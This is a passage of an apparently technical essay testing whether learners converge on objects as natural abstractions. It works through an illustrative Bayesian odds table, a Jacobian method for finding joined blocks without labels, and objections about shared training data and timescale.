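The counterexample in that post involves a channel with a million random bits of input. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that it is unrelated random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in $2^{50}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet the first agent has a natural latent that contains the whole million-bit message, while the second has one that contains nothing. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

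The post also offers a partial repair, which constructs each agent's latent by resampling every variable from the others. The two new latents still differ by about a million bits, but their implications about the message differ by only about 100. One commenter doubted that networks trained on slightly different data would disagree in the way these agents do. That doubt seems reasonable for the extreme case, but a milder disagreement could easily arise in rendered scenes. Suppose one learner treats two loose blocks as glued together, and its loss is 20 bits higher whenever something pushes them. If a push occurs in one frame out of 10,000, its average loss rises by only 0.002 bits per frame. The designer should therefore apply the threshold separately to the frames that follow a push.

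### How much a result should change our minds

We can compare results using Bayes' rule. Suppose we start 50 percent confident that objects are natural abstractions for many kinds of learner, and the alternative is that each learner groups by whatever its design makes easiest. For each result, we multiply the odds by the ratio of its probability if objects are natural abstractions to its probability under the alternative.

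The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, not measured. In the last three rows, color conflicts with the objects while motion aligns with them, and the probabilities are conditional on the quality of the learner's predictions.

| Result | Probability if objects are natural | Probability under the alternative | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the objects while color is aligned | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
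| Predicts well and finds the objects | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Predicts well but groups differently | 0.10 | 0.80 | 11% |
| Predicts badly and groups differently | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% |

For the first row, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. This raises the odds from 1 to 1.06, which is a probability of 1.06/2.06, or about 51 percent. The learner did what the hypothesis predicts, but a learner that only follows color would nearly always have done the same.

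More successes of this kind add little evidence either. Ten independent successes would raise our confidence to about 63 percent, but ten datasets of single-colored objects are not independent tests. If a learner succeeds on one by grouping colors, it will probably succeed on the others too.

The second row depends heavily on the 0.20 figure. Someone who thinks most networks have a built-in preference for compact moving regions might use 0.60 instead, which would leave them only 60 percent confident. Testing with scattered dots should narrow this disagreement.

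### Do the designer's labels assume the answer?

A critic could object that the test is circular. A person decides what the objects are, the program saves that decision as masks, and a learner passes if its output matches the masks. Passing would then show only that the learner matches a human concept.

The masks affect only the score, and the designer doesn't have to base the objects on human categories. A random process can choose which cubes the rods join, even if nobody would naturally call the result an object. The physics then determines what moves together.

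It is even possible to find the groups without masks. In the comments on his post, Wentworth suggested simulating some realistic objects and calculating how each part's final state depends on every part's initial state. Consider four equal blocks on a frictionless surface, where slightly flexible rods join the first to the second and the third to the fourth. After the vibrations die down, each pair moves at the average of its two starting velocities. The effect of each starting velocity (columns) on each final velocity (rows) is

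$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nonzero entries form two squares, one for each pair of joined blocks. No one had to label the pairs.

Wentworth proposed using the matrix's singular vectors, which are the patterns of initial change that have separate effects on the outcome. He conjectured that each important vector would cover the parts of a single object. This can fail when objects are identical. In this example, the two important patterns are a change to the first pair and a change to the second, but they have equal strength, so any mixture of them is also a valid singular vector. Looking directly at the nonzero entries avoids this problem. Neither method works well in a chaotic simulation, where tiny initial changes grow until they affect everything, and Wentworth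 acknowledges this as a large limitation.

This reply doesn't fully answer the critic, because a person still chose a world with rigid rods and decided that velocity after about a second matters. If a learner finds the groups, that shows they can be recovered in that kind of world. Testing whether people would call them objects requires experiments with human participants.

### Shared data and a shared scale

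Another objection grants that learners agree but attributes the agreement to the similar data they learn from. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge in practice: people manage to communicate, children learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain structures that people can interpret, and engineers can merge parts of different networks. But people have similar bodies and live in similar surroundings, and most large networks train on photographs and text that people produced.

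The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* develops this objection. Cameras record visible light at speeds that suit human perception, and people point them at what interests them. On this account, networks with similar built-in biases that learn from these pictures converge on the statistics of the world as people record it, and a learner with other data could form quite different concepts.

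In the comments on his post, Wentworth accepted that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential agents use it, because knowing it then helps to predict distant parts of the world. This makes human artifacts a problem for any test whose data include them. Photographs are full of things that people made to fit their own concepts. Mugs have handles because people have hands, and shops arrange mugs together because people think of them as one kind of thing. A network that learns to recognize mugs from photographs has found a real regularity, but one that people created. Captions make the problem worse, because a network trained to predict them is rewarded for learning the categories of the language.

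One commenter on the essay replied that the order of events in the world constrains what a network learns more than "just shared data" suggests. The commenter reported that shuffling this order removed 95 percent of the signal in one model, and that the same kind of signal carried over from text to gene expression. These results are hard to evaluate from a brief comment and don't concern visual objects, but they suggest a useful control, which is to shuffle the frames of a training video. Shuffling keeps every image but destroys the motion, so a learner that still finds the same objects isn't getting them from common fate.

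Rendered scenes can remove most of the human artifacts. The designer can use randomly generated shapes and joints, and train every network from scratch. The designer would have to leave out features from DINOv2 and similar networks, because those networks are trained on photographs. If very different learners still found the objects, shared training photographs could not explain the result.

Scale is harder to remove, because which parts move together depends on how long we watch. A push travels through ceramic at roughly 5 kilometers per second, so it takes about 20 microseconds to cross a cup 10 centimeters wide. In a video with one frame per microsecond, pushing one side of the cup has no effect on the other side for about 20 frames. A learner trained only on ten-frame clips would have no evidence from pushes that the two sides belong together.

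The designer can test the effect of timescale by simulating the same objects at several timescales and training some learners on each one and others on all of them. If learners that see only microseconds disagreed with learners that see only seconds, the hypothesis would be limited to learners at similar timescales. It would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if learners that see both predicted the cup's motion accurately without needing to treat the cup as a unit.
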